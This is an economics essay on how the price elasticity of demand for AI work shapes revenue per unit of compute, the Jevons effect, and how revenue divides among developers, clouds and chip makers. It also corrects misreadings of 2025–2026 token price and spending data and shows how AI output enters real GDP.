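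A shift in demand also moves the price further when demand is inelastic. If D doubles and output does not change, the price quadruples with an elasticity of 0.5 but rises only 41 percent with an elasticity of 2. A model that assumes a low elasticity therefore depends heavily on its forecast of demand.

Adoption raises D when more law firms start to buy AI reviews at the current price. A new use belongs in D if buyers would have paid last year's price for it. If it became worthwhile only because the price fell, the elasticity already covers it, and adding it to D would count it twice. A better model raises D if it can review merger agreements, which no earlier model could handle. It raises *a* if it does the same standard reviews with fewer operations, and a single release can do both.

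Rising revenue at falling prices is therefore not enough to determine the elasticity. Suppose the price halves and revenue doubles, so buyers take four times as much work. That fits either an elasticity of 2 with no growth in D or an elasticity of 1 with D doubling. If compute then rises tenfold with D and *a* fixed, total revenue will more than triple if the elasticity is 2 but will not change if it is 1.

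### The Jevons effect

People often invoke the Jevons effect to argue that cheaper AI will bring in more money. The English economist William Stanley Jevons studied Britain's use of coal in the 1860s, when steam engines needed much less of it than before to do the same work. *Quotes, data and comments*, a page of extracts from his book *The Coal Question*, includes his conclusion that, as a rule, "new modes of economy will lead to an increase of consumption".

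His claim is about the input, coal, as well as the work that steam engines did with it. In AI, the input is compute. To see when the effect occurs, suppose that anyone can rent as many chips as they like for $20,000 a year each, and that competition keeps the price of a review equal to the cost of the compute it uses. Software then improves threefold, so the price of a review falls from $2.00 to $0.67.

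| Elasticity | Reviews | Chips in use | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the improvement | 10 million | 1,000 | $20 million |
| 0.5 | 17.3 million | 577 | $11.5 million |
| 1 | 30 million | 1,000 | $20 million |
| 2 | 90 million | 3,000 | $60 million |

Buyers order more reviews at all three elasticities, but compute use grows only when *e* is 2. Compute use is proportional to a^(e−1), so the Jevons effect requires an elasticity above one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) states the same condition for spending. The two conditions match here because the rent per chip is fixed, so spending rises and falls with the number of chips. If the number of chips is fixed instead, as in the software example, revenue per chip rises only when the elasticity is above one. In practice, a rise in demand for compute will probably increase both the number of chips and their rent.

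Jevons himself warned against overlooking the cost of the improved engine. Similarly, when a lawyer has to check each AI review, the lawyer's time is part of the cost, and buyers respond to the full cost. If that time costs $5, cutting the AI's charge from $2.00 to $0.67 lowers the full cost of a review by only 19 percent.

It is not settled whether the price elasticity of demand for AI is above or below one. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* predicts that demand for AI inference will be elastic because lower prices make new uses worthwhile. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimate short-run elasticities just above one, and the studies of cloud computing cited in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) give estimates from about 0.5 to 1.2. Demirer and colleagues see limited scope for a Jevons effect in their result, which is consistent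 with the formula. With an elasticity of 1.1, a threefold gain in efficiency increases the use of compute by only 12 percent.

A jump in the use of one product is weak evidence of the elasticity of the whole market. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that when OpenAI discounted Terra and Luna in the summer of 2026, daily token use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna. Most of the share these models gained came from other developers, so some of the increase was customers switching sellers. Estimating *e* from these increases would overstate the elasticity for all AI work.

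### When a seller grows and becomes poorer

If the elasticity is below one, AI companies as a group do more work and earn less. In *Immiserizing Growth*, Bhagwati (1958) worked out when something similar can happen to a whole country. His model has two countries, two goods and full employment, and only one of the countries grows. As that country exports more, the price of its exports falls relative to that of its imports. If the fall is large enough, growth leaves the country worse off.

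Suppose the data center is the only business on an island that sells all its reviews abroad and imports everything it consumes. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tenfold expansion cuts the island's export earnings from $20 million to $2 million. The islanders can then buy only a tenth as many imports, although they produce ten times as many reviews.

Most countries have some protection against this. Under Bhagwati's criterion, growth makes a country poorer only if three terms add up to less than one minus the elasticity of foreign demand for its exports. The first term measures how readily consumers switch away from imports as imports become more expensive, and the second measures how readily producers switch to making the imported good. The third is the share of new capacity that would go into making that good if prices stayed the same. On the island all three are zero, so the criterion reduces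 to an elasticity below one, which is also the condition for total revenue to fall. In a more varied economy the first two terms are usually positive, so foreign demand has to be even less elastic for growth to make the country poorer. The exception is growth that draws workers and capital away from the industry competing with imports, which makes the third term negative.

Falling revenue is mostly a transfer from sellers to buyers, so the world as a whole does not lose what the island loses. Buyers used to pay $20 million for the first 10 million reviews and now pay $200,000, so they gain exactly the $19.8 million that the island loses on those reviews. They also pay $1.8 million for another 90 million reviews, which are worth about $18 million a year to them on this demand curve, so they gain from the extra work too. The investment can still be a mistake. At $40,000 each, the 9,000 new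 chips cost $360 million, far more than the extra reviews would be worth over the few years that the chips last. That loss comes from spending too much to produce the reviews, and would remain even if the price had not fallen.

Bhagwati (1969), in *The Generalized Theory of Distortions and Welfare*, attributes losses like the island's to a failure to use market power. A country that set the best possible tariff both before and after it grew would always gain from growing. The island could protect itself more simply by running only 1,000 of its 10,000 chips, which would bring the price back to $2.00 and export earnings back to $20 million. If each chip had a separate owner, each owner would earn more by running it whatever the others did, and together they would drive the price down to two cents. The tenfold example with an elasticity of 0.5 therefore assumes competition among sellers, since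 a single owner would leave most of the chips idle.

### Who keeps the revenue

The price depends on how much work reaches the market and how much buyers want it. Market power changes the price only by keeping some work off the market, but it also affects how companies divide the revenue. A modeller can therefore calculate *r* first and then divide it among the companies.

Suppose a model developer hires each chip from a cloud company for $14,000 a year and earns $20,000 a year with it. The cloud company paid $40,000 for each chip, or $10,000 a year over four years, and spends $2,000 a year on power and upkeep. The table starts from 1,000 chips and an elasticity of one, and shows where each chip's revenue goes. The developer's share is what it has left to pay for training and staff.

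| | Start | Chips scarce, developers compete | The same, and the chip maker raises its price | Chips plentiful, all sellers compete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a review | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.20 |
| Revenue per chip | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 | $12,000 |
| Developer | $6,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Cloud | $2,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Cost of the chip | $10,000 | $10,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 |
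| Power and upkeep | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

If chips are scarce, competition among developers does not lower the price users pay. The 1,000 chips can do only 10 million reviews, and buyers will pay $2.00 each for that many. Developers bid against one another for chips until the rent reaches $20,000 per chip. The cloud keeps the extra rent unless the chip maker raises the price of a chip, here from $40,000 to $64,000. Users benefit only when more chips come into service. In the last column, 1,667 chips are in service and the price of a review has fallen to the cost of its compute.

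A single developer with a model that nobody could match might still keep the price at $2.00 by using only 1,000 of the 1,667 chips. A chip shortage could produce the same price, but rents would then be far above the cost of owning a chip. If rents are close to that cost while AI work sells for much more than the compute it uses, the developer has market power.

How much a developer can charge above its costs depends on how easily its customers can leave. The standard rule is that the margin, as a share of the price, equals one divided by the elasticity of demand for the developer's own product. An elasticity of 5 allows a margin of a fifth of the price, and an elasticity of 2 allows half. A developer can face an elasticity of 5 even if the elasticity for AI work as a whole is 0.5, because customers can switch to another developer without buying much less AI work. *The Economic Depreciation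 of Artificial Intelligence Capital* derives a version of the rule in which a developer with a larger market share can charge a larger margin. It also estimates an elasticity of about 0.7 for a typical model. This conflicts with the rule, because a seller facing an elasticity below one could earn more by raising its price. The estimate may be too low because expensive models have advantages that the data do not capture.

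Open-weight models, which any cloud provider can run without paying the developer, should reduce developers' margins. Demirer and colleagues find them about 90 percent cheaper than closed models of the same measured intelligence. But Nagle and Yue (2025) found that closed models still handled 80 percent of tokens on OpenRouter, at an average of six times the price. Many customers evidently see a difference that the tests don't measure, or find it difficult or expensive to switch.

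Developers compete mostly by releasing new models. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* finds that the price of a given quality of AI work falls by 71 percent a year, although the list prices of existing models rarely change. Customers switch to newer models, and other developers' releases take about four fifths of the revenue share that an older model loses. A chip owner is much less exposed to this competition than the developer of the old model, since the same chip can run its replacement.

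In 2026 the price of tokens fell while the price of renting chips rose. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from Ramp, a corporate spending platform, showing that the average price American businesses paid per million tokens fell 41 percent from its peak in March, to 68 cents in September. Anthropic still charged 90 cents, compared with OpenAI's 48, and Ramp's chief economist thought Anthropic probably had some pricing power, though less than before. *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (Scott, 2026) reports that the cloud company Nebius raised its hourly rates for four kinds of Nvidia chip by 17 to 21 percent, starting in October.

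A developer that paid 20 percent more for its chips and received 41 percent less per token would need about twice as many tokens from each chip to keep the same percentage margin. Better software and smaller models, which need less computing per token, may each have provided some of the extra tokens. Part of the fall in Ramp's average came from customers switching to smaller models. If tokens per chip rose by less than that, developers' margins shrank, and clouds and chip makers kept more of each dollar that users spent.

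## Reading the price and spending data of 2025 and 2026

Revenue per unit of compute (*r*) falls less as compute grows if demand for AI work is elastic. There are now two years of sales data for estimating that elasticity, and commentators quote figures from below one to almost seven. Most of the high figures come from comparing two totals, which does not measure elasticity.

### Comparing sellers of the same model

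Better AI models cost more and attract more customers, so a simple comparison of prices and quantities makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sell the same model. On OpenRouter, customers can often choose among several hosts that run the same open-weight model at different prices. OpenRouter's public pages list what each host charges and how many tokens the largest hosts process each day.

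The researchers collected 32,539 daily observations, each for one host and one model. They then estimated how the logarithm of tokens varied with the logarithm of price, with allowances for the host's speed, its delay before the first token and the longest text it accepts. The result depends heavily on which sales they compared:

| Comparison | Elasticity | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All hosts and models on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
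| The same, with an allowance for each model's general popularity | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Hosts of the same model on the same day, with an allowance for each host's usual sales | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because it does not account for quality. Demirer and colleagues prefer the last estimate. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be above or below one. The estimate also covers only open-weight models, because hosts of a closed model nearly all charge the same price, which leaves almost no price differences to compare. Open-weight models handled about a quarter of OpenRouter's tokens in December 2025.

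OpenRouter customers can name a host or let OpenRouter's software pick one, and the software takes price into account. Part of the measured response to price therefore comes from the software sending existing requests to cheaper hosts, which creates no new requests.

### Switching hosts and buying more

A host that cuts its price gains some customers from other hosts and some new work. Only the new work counts toward the elasticity needed for a growth model. The preferred estimate compares hosts of the same AI model on the same day, so it cannot separate new work from customers switching hosts.

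Suppose two hosts each sell 100 million tokens a day, and one cuts its price by 10 percent. In one market, its sales rise to 106 million and the other host's fall to 94 million. In another, its sales rise to 112 million and the other host still sells 100 million. The ratio between the two hosts' sales is almost the same in both markets, so the method gives an elasticity of about 1.1 for each. But if both hosts cut their prices by 10 percent, total sales in the first market stay at 200 million, a market-wide elasticity of zero, while total sales in the second rise to 224 million, an elasticity of 1.1.

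So the estimate is best used as a rough ceiling on the market's short-run elasticity. Demirer and colleagues also expect the market-wide elasticity to be substantially smaller than their estimate.

Demand may be more elastic over several years. A company deciding whether to build a customer-service system around AI would have to write software, test it and reorganize some jobs, so it does not change its plans when one host is cheaper for a day. A lasting price fall can bring in such projects. Demirer and colleagues make this point themselves, and say it fits the huge growth in the number of tokens sold.

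Their case studies of new models offer some support. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not especially capable, seems instead to have added to total use. So does xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, which some programming tools offered free. These comparisons of usage before and after a launch could also reflect a large new customer arriving in the same week.

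OpenRouter's data on the summer discounts for two GPT-5.6 models support the same conclusion. OpenRouter reports that nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using it, and that daily token use was higher after the discounts ended than during them. But a few very large users accounted for most of that, and OpenAI had meanwhile cut the models' list prices, so the data can't isolate the effect of habit.

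No one has yet published an estimate of the long-run elasticity of all AI work. A modeller can reasonably run the model with values of 0.5, 1 and 2 and see which conclusions hold for all three.

### Three prices that move differently

Demirer and colleagues found that the price of the cheapest model in the class of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, fell about 1,000-fold in two years, or roughly 32-fold a year. Yet the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid hardly changed during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens sent to models and between about $2 and $4 per million tokens received.

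Customers had moved to better models. On a common index of test performance, the median token came from a model scoring 0.30 in January 2025 and from one scoring 0.44 by the end of the year. The *p* in r = pa is the price of work of fixed quality, so it needs a figure like the thousandfold fall. The average price paid, multiplied by the number of tokens, gives spending, but it doesn't show how much cheaper a given piece of work has become.

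List prices moved in both directions in 2026. Tunguz reports in *There's not enough AI* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 in July at $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80 percent the same month.

The average price paid can fall without any seller changing a price. Ramp found that in April 2026 businesses paid an average of $1.00 per million tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.40 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. At these prices, a company that uses only Opus and then moves half of its tokens to Haiku lowers its average price by 30 percent, to $0.70.

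### What buyers paid in 2026

Three organizations publish regular series on token prices, and each covers a different part of the market.

| Series | What it covers | Change in average price |
|---|---|---|
| Ramp | American businesses' purchases from OpenAI and Anthropic | Down 48 percent from late February to October, from $1.22 per million tokens |
| Silicon Data | A broader group of models, weighted by use | Down 54 percent from late May to October, from $2.07 |
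| OpenRouter | Paid use of many developers' models on one marketplace | Down 84 percent from early January to late November |

The Ramp and Silicon Data figures come from Phillips (2026), *The AI boom has a new complication*. Phillips attributes the falls to cheaper models, price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and the growing use of agents, which reuse a lot of stored text at a low price.

#### Ramp

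Token spending by Ramp's customers grew quickly until the summer of 2026. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that average monthly spending per business rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Spending stopped growing in August and September 2026, though the number of tokens continued to rise. The companies that used AI most led the slowdown. According to Roytburg, the top 1 percent of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10 percent in August, and the leading models' share of usage fell from about 53 percent in early August to 45 percent in September.

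For October, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports a 1.65 percent rise in AI spending and a 21 percent fall in the average price over a month. If both figures cover the same purchases, customers used about 29 percent more tokens (1.0165 divided by 0.79).

In such monthly figures, changes at a few hundred similar companies can look like a change in the whole economy's demand. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, calculates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic get from business customers, and most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. The median business spent $16.32 per employee a month, compared with $10,200 at the median company in the top 1 percent.

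Prices from separate Ramp publications should not be joined into one series. Ramp's figures by model include an overall average of $0.72 for April 2026, only weeks after its index peaked well above a dollar. Prices could have fallen that fast, but a difference in method is more likely.

#### Silicon Data

Silicon Data's LLM Token Expenditure Index has a misleading name, because it measures dollars per million tokens. Fortune (2026) cited it in June as evidence that spending on large language models had doubled since late 2025. If the index doubled, buyers were paying twice as much per token on average, probably because they were choosing more expensive models. Their total spending also depends on how many tokens they bought, which the index does not measure.

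The same caution applies now that the index has fallen, because it can fall without any model getting cheaper. *Tokenomics* (Flight, 2026) quotes Silicon Data's explanation that the index can drop because models become cheaper, users switch to more efficient ones, or purchases spread beyond a few expensive models.

#### OpenRouter

OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) has the most complete series, with prices, tokens and spending all from the same transactions. From early January to late November, paid tokens grew 52-fold and spending grew 8.4-fold, so the average price per token fell by 84 percent (8.4 / 52 ≈ 0.16).

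Much of the change comes from agents. Customer accounts that behave like agents sent 19 percent of tokens in December 2025 and 79 percent in November 2026. At each step, an agent resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model. The host can store, or cache, most of this text and charges far less to reuse it. On average, OpenRouter's customers paid nearly 8 times as much for a new input token as for a cached one, and 28 times as much for an output token as for a cached one.

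Between early January and early November, the average price per million tokens fell from $1.00 to $0.12 for agents and from $0.82 to $0.41 for people. In a rough calculation that counts all non-agent use at the price for people, the combined average fell by 79 percent. It would have fallen by 58 percent if agents' share of use had stayed at its December level. Even the smaller figure overstates the fall in the price of a given token, because agents also moved toward cached text and cheaper models.

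For the same reason, a 52-fold rise in tokens does not mean that AI output (*X*) rose 52-fold. Re-reading a stored file takes little computing, and a buyer would not regard 40 readings as 40 times as much work as one.

### Dividing volume growth by the price fall

The commonest mistake with these data is to divide the growth in volume by the fall in price and call the result an elasticity. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, says that a 1 percent price drop brings 4.3 percent more tokens on Ramp and 6.8 percent more on OpenRouter. The Ramp figure follows from an 11.1-fold rise in tokens and a 43 percent fall in price:

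ln(11.1) / ln(1/0.57) = 4.3

The inputs are inconsistent. Tunguz also reports that spending rose 4.7-fold. If buyers spent 4.7 times as much on 11.1 times as many tokens, the average price fell to 42 percent of its old level, a drop of 58 percent rather than 43. With that price drop, the same calculation gives 2.8.

Correcting the arithmetic still does not produce an elasticity, because the price fall did not cause all the extra use. In this period, new companies began to buy AI, developers released better models, and agents became good enough for long programming tasks. All of that raised the size of demand, D. Writing the demand curve X = D · p^(−e) for two dates and taking logarithms shows what the ratio contains:

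ln(X₂/X₁) / ln(p₁/p₂) = e + ln(D₂/D₁) / ln(p₁/p₂)

The left side is the ratio that Tunguz computed. It equals the elasticity only if demand, D, did not change. If D grew while the price fell, the ratio is higher than the elasticity, and the error is largest when the price fell only slightly.

The corrected Ramp figures are consistent with very different elasticities, depending on how much D grew:

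| Elasticity | Growth in D that fits the Ramp data | Effect on revenue of ten times the output, with D fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.2-fold | Falls to a tenth |
| 1 | 4.7-fold | No change |
| 2 | 2.0-fold | Rises 3.2-fold |
| 2.8 | None | Rises 4.4-fold |

Every row reproduces the same history, but their forecasts differ widely. A modeller who takes 2.8 from these data predicts that revenue will grow strongly with compute even without new customers.

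#### Why the ratio fell during 2026

OpenRouter publishes a similar ratio, which it calls price elasticity. *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it was 5.5 in the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 in the third and 1.2 in the fourth up to mid-November. Buyers' sensitivity to price could hardly have changed that much in six months. A simpler explanation is that prices may have begun to fall faster, which can lower the ratio in the formula even if the true elasticity stays the same. For example, if the true elasticity is 1 throughout and D grows by 20 percent each quarter, the ratio is 4.6 in a quarter when the price falls by 5 percent and 1.4 in a quarter when it falls by 40 percent.

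Kedrosky (2026), in *Chart of the Day*, makes a different mistake with the same data, taking flat spending as a sign that elasticity "falls ever closer to zero". In the latest four weeks that EconoTimes covers, token use rose 39 percent while spending did not change, so the average price fell 28 percent and the ratio was exactly one. With an elasticity of zero and no growth in demand, token use would have stayed level and spending would have fallen 28 percent.

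Kedrosky may still be right to worry, because flat spending in a market that is still gaining customers and uses suggests that demand is inelastic, at least over a few weeks. If D grew by 10 percent over those four weeks, for example, the elasticity that fits the data is about 0.7. The shift toward cached text weakens this inference, since some of the extra tokens were cached ones, which are cheaper.

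#### Anthropic's sales after a price cut

Tunguz cites Anthropic's S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, as evidence of high elasticity. According to Tunguz, the filing shows that revenue grew 13.6-fold to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Quarterly sales growth rose from 48 to 132 percent when Opus 4.5 reduced the cost of a task in November 2025.

But Opus 4.5 was a new model as well as a cheaper way to get a task done. Customers who would have paid the old price for its better work belong in D, and the sales figures do not separate them from customers who came because of the lower cost. Anthropic may also have taken some of this business from other developers. The figures show that a developer can increase revenue very quickly while its work becomes cheaper, but not how much of the increase the lower cost caused.

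A better estimate needs a price change unrelated to demand. A developer could, for example, give randomly chosen customers a lasting discount and track everything they spend on AI, including purchases from other developers. That would remove the effects of demand growth and most of the effects of switching between developers from the estimate.

### Token prices fell while chip rents rose

Tunguz reports that rents for AI chips at specialist cloud companies rose 48 percent over the past year, and that CoreWeave, one of the largest, charges 30 to 50 percent more when customers renew. Token prices fell over the same period.

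Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, interprets this as a squeeze on AI companies, whose costs already exceed what they can charge, by a growing margin. Tunguz instead argues that smaller models, reusing past answers and routing easy questions to cheap models have reduced the cost of a token faster than rents have risen.

Which reading is right depends on how many more tokens a chip now produces in an hour. Suppose a chip rents for $2.00 an hour and produces 4 million tokens, which sell for $1.00 per million. A year later the rent is 48 percent higher and the token price has halved:

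| | Start | Same output per chip | Output up 1.5-fold | Output up 3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per chip-hour | 4 million | 4 million | 6 million | 12 million |
| Revenue per chip-hour | $4.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Rent | $2.00 | $2.96 | $2.96 | $2.96 |
| Left for the developer | $2.00 | –$0.96 | $0.04 | $3.04 |

The price changes are identical in the last three columns, but *r* halves in one and rises by half in another. Which reading is right therefore matters for a growth model as well as for investors. If output per chip barely rose, each chip now earns less, and the higher rents depend on investors' money or on hopes of later sales. If output per chip tripled, each chip earns more, and the higher rents are a share of that gain.

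Tunguz does not date the 11.1-fold rise in tokens, but it probably covers about a year, since the full 97 weeks of Ramp data show an 85-fold rise. If the price fell by 43 percent over that year, the central assumption of threefold yearly software gains implies that revenue per chip rose by 71 percent, more than rents did. If the price fell by 58 percent, as the spending figures imply, revenue per chip rose by only 27 percent, and rent took a larger share of it. So *r* could have risen while developers' margins shrank.

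This is only a rough check, because there seems to be no public series of tokens per chip-hour across a developer's whole fleet. SemiAnalysis's comparison of Blackwell and Hopper chips would allow for a much larger gain, but a developer's fleet contains both kinds. Any series would have to separate cached tokens from new ones, or a shift toward agents would look like a huge gain in efficiency.

Developers' gross margins would also be useful evidence. Tunguz plans to watch whether the leading developers can keep theirs above 40 percent in 2027. If margins held steady while chip rents rose and token prices fell, that would mean output per chip had risen enough to offset most of the combined effect, provided that developers account for training and free users the same way each year.

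### OpenAI's $10 billion per gigawatt

Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, says the company's revenue "directly tracks available compute". Its annual revenue per gigawatt stayed at about $10 billion while compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to about 1.9 in 2025, based on the figures in the first section.

At least four things besides compute affected the ratio, so we can't conclude from it that the next gigawatt will also earn $10 billion.

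OpenAI's models improved, and so did the chips and the software that ran them. Far more people and companies were using AI by 2025. Both raised demand at the same time as compute grew. The formulas for constant-elasticity demand show how much growth in D it would take to produce these figures. Epoch AI's conversion implies that OpenAI's compute grew 17-fold in H100-equivalents over the two years. If software efficiency tripled each year, and the share of compute that served customers stayed the same, OpenAI's output grew about 153-fold (17 × 9) while its revenue grew tenfold. The required growth in D is then the revenue multiple to the power *e* times the output multiple to the power 1 − *e*:

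| Elasticity | Required growth in demand for OpenAI's work, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 1.5 | 2.6-fold |
| 2 | Falls by a third |

On these assumptions, an elasticity of 2 is hard to believe, because it requires demand to have shrunk while large numbers of customers were arriving. Assuming slower software progress would make it more plausible. The other rows are all possible, and none implies that revenue per gigawatt is constant when demand is unchanged. The elasticity here is also for OpenAI alone, so it includes the effect of customers won from competitors and lost to them.

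Compute was also scarce. Friar believes more of it would have brought in customers and revenue faster, which suggests OpenAI was limiting what people could use at the prices it charged. In such a market, extra compute can earn as much as existing compute until the shortage ends, so data from before then would not show that revenue per chip was about to fall. Suppose the data center with 1,000 chips charges $2.00 per review, and customers want 15 million reviews at that price but can get only 10 million. The next 500 chips bring in $20,000 each, like the first 1,000. If the owner then adds another 500 and the elasticity is one, total revenue stays at $30 million and revenue per chip drops to $15,000.

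The fourth complication is that OpenAI's total includes compute used for training and research. As a hypothetical example, if half of its 0.2 gigawatts served customers in 2023 and three quarters of its 1.9 gigawatts did so in 2025, revenue per gigawatt of serving compute fell from $20 billion to about $14 billion, although revenue per gigawatt of total compute barely changed. OpenAI does not give the actual shares alongside its totals.

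Cause and effect may also run in both directions. Friar says OpenAI commits capital in stages as signs of demand appear. If a company buys compute in proportion to expected sales and its forecasts are accurate, its ratio of revenue to compute will stay steady whatever the elasticity is.

Friar's series ends in 2025, so it does not cover the period when spending growth slowed on Ramp and OpenRouter. Anthropic's revenue figures extend into 2026, but Tunguz gives no matching figure for its compute. Anthropic's announced capacity is not a usable substitute, because much of it is not yet in service.

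### A checklist for claims that revenue keeps pace with compute

1. Match the scope. Revenue and compute should belong to the same companies and the same dates, and the compute should be in service. Compare results in gigawatts and in H100-equivalents, because the trend can differ.

2. Separate training from serving. If the split is unknown, try a range of shares and see whether the trend changes direction.

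3. Multiply price by volume. The result should equal spending. If it does not, the figures probably cover different products, customers or periods.

4. Identify the price. Use the price of work of fixed quality to measure how much cheaper AI has become, and the average price paid to reconcile tokens with spending. Check how much of any fall came from cached text or cheaper models.

5. Look for missing buyers. Ramp's card data leave out many large contracts and purchases through cloud marketplaces, where Anthropic makes nearly half its sales, according to Tunguz. OpenRouter's spending data exclude subscriptions and direct purchases from developers.

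6. Ask what caused the price change behind any elasticity. A ratio of two totals includes growth in demand, and an estimate from competing hosts includes customers who switched. Neither can go straight into a model of the whole market.

7. Check for rationing. Waiting lists, usage limits and sold-out chips mean that recent compute may have earned more than later compute will.

8. Work out how much demand must grow at elasticities of 0.5, 1 and 2. Someone who expects revenue to keep pace should be able to name the customers and uses that will supply that growth.

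## Adding AI output into real growth

How much a rise in AI output adds to economic growth depends partly on what people spend on it. Economists usually measure growth with real gross domestic product (GDP), a country's total real output. Statisticians combine goods as different as contract reviews, haircuts and houses by weighting each by its share of spending. AI output can therefore increase many times and barely change real GDP if buyers spend little on it.

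### Spending shares as weights

Over a short period, a good's contribution to real growth is its share of spending times the growth of its quantity. The growth rate of the whole economy is the sum of these contributions:

g = σ₁g₁ + σ₂g₂ + …

Here σ₁ is the first good's share of spending and g₁ is the growth of its quantity. If AI work accounts for 1 percent of spending and grows 20 percent in a quarter while everything else grows 0.5 percent, real output grows about 0.7 percent, of which AI work contributes 0.2 percentage points. For the next quarter, the modeller calculates new shares from that quarter's prices and quantities. Multiplying the quarterly growth factors gives a chained index.

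AI's weight in real growth is its revenue divided by total spending. Constant physical productivity, the assumption that each unit of compute does the same work as compute grows, determines how fast AI output grows but not this weight. Suppose compute triples every year, software does not improve, and AI starts at 1 percent of spending. Suppose also that the size of demand for AI (D) and the output of everything else stay constant. The table shows how many percentage points AI adds to real growth, with the spending shares updated continuously.

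| Elasticity of demand | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |

The chips do the same work in every row. With an elasticity of 1, AI's share stays at 1 percent, so each tripling of AI output adds the same amount to real growth. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending on AI falls by two-thirds each year, and by the fifth year another tripling adds very little. The economy would have to grow as fast as AI output only if AI made everything people buy.

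### Three values for ten times the work

Take again the data center that grows from 1,000 chips to 10,000, starting with revenue of $20 million. The gain, in multiples of the initial revenue, depends on how a modeller values the extra 90 million reviews:

| Valuation | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra reviews at the old price | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Area under the demand curve | 0.90 | 2.30 | 4.32 |
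| Change in revenue | –0.90 | 0 | 2.16 |

The old-price figure values the extra reviews, which number nine times the original quantity, at $2.00 each, but buyers would not have paid that much for most of them. The height of the demand curve at any quantity is what somebody will pay for one more review, so the area under the curve between the old quantity and the new one is what the extra reviews are worth to buyers.

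To calculate the area, let x be output as a multiple of its starting level. On a constant-elasticity curve the price is then x^(−1/e) times the old price. Adding up the value of each small increase from 1 to k gives

V = ∫₁ᵏ x^(−1/e) dx = (k^(1−1/e) − 1) / (1 − 1/e)

or ln k when *e* is 1. The numerator is the change in revenue. With an elasticity of 2, the area is therefore exactly twice the gain in revenue. With an elasticity of 0.5, the two are the same size but have opposite signs.

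When the elasticity is below one, the area also has a ceiling of e/(1 − e). At 0.5 the ceiling is 1, so the extra reviews cannot be worth more than the $20 million that buyers were already spending each year, no matter how many there are.

The calculation assumes that the elasticity is the same over the whole range and that D and the prices of other goods do not change. It also assumes that nobody rations the reviews, so they go to whoever values them most. Finally, it assumes that reviews are a small enough part of buyers' budgets that the price fall doesn't make buyers noticeably richer, which would shift the curve. The area is a gross value, before subtracting the cost of 9,000 more chips.

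Chained growth comes close to this area when AI is a small part of the economy, because at each step it counts the new output at roughly the price of the moment. Suppose the data center belongs to an economy that spends $2 billion a year, so that reviews begin at 1 percent of spending. If nothing else changes, the tenfold rise increases real output by these percentages:

| Method | e = 0.5 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
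|---|---|---|---|
| Old prices throughout | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Fisher index, one step | 4.5 | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| Chained index, updated continuously | 0.9 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| New prices throughout | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.9 |

The Fisher index averages the old-price and new-price figures, so when a price falls 90 percent between two measurements, the old-price figure makes the average far too high. The error is negligible for a good that grows 5 percent a year, but Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output has been growing more than 20-fold a year. Dividing the tenfold rise into ten equal percentage steps reduces the Fisher figure from 4.9 to 2.35 percent, close to the exact answer of 2.33. A modeller with annual data should therefore interpolate prices and quantities within the year before chaining them.

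### When businesses buy the AI

So far the reviews have been a final good, something people buy for its own sake. Much AI work is instead an intermediate input, which a business uses up in making something else. GDP counts only final purchases, because the price of a finished product already includes the cost of its inputs.

*Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025), a BEA working paper, gives the example of a software design company that pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells custom software for $100. The AI provider adds $25 of value and the design company adds $75, so they contribute $100 to GDP, not the $125 of their combined sales. If the code generator makes the design company more productive, the benefit appears in that company's profits, where nobody can separate it from other profit.

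Suppose the code generator now does ten times as much work for the same $25, but the design company still sells the same software for $100. A statistician who adjusts for quality records ten times as much real output at the AI provider and ten times as much real input at the design company. These cancel, so real GDP does not change. If the design company instead delivers 10 percent more software, real GDP in this two-company economy rises by 10 percent, and the increase is counted under software.

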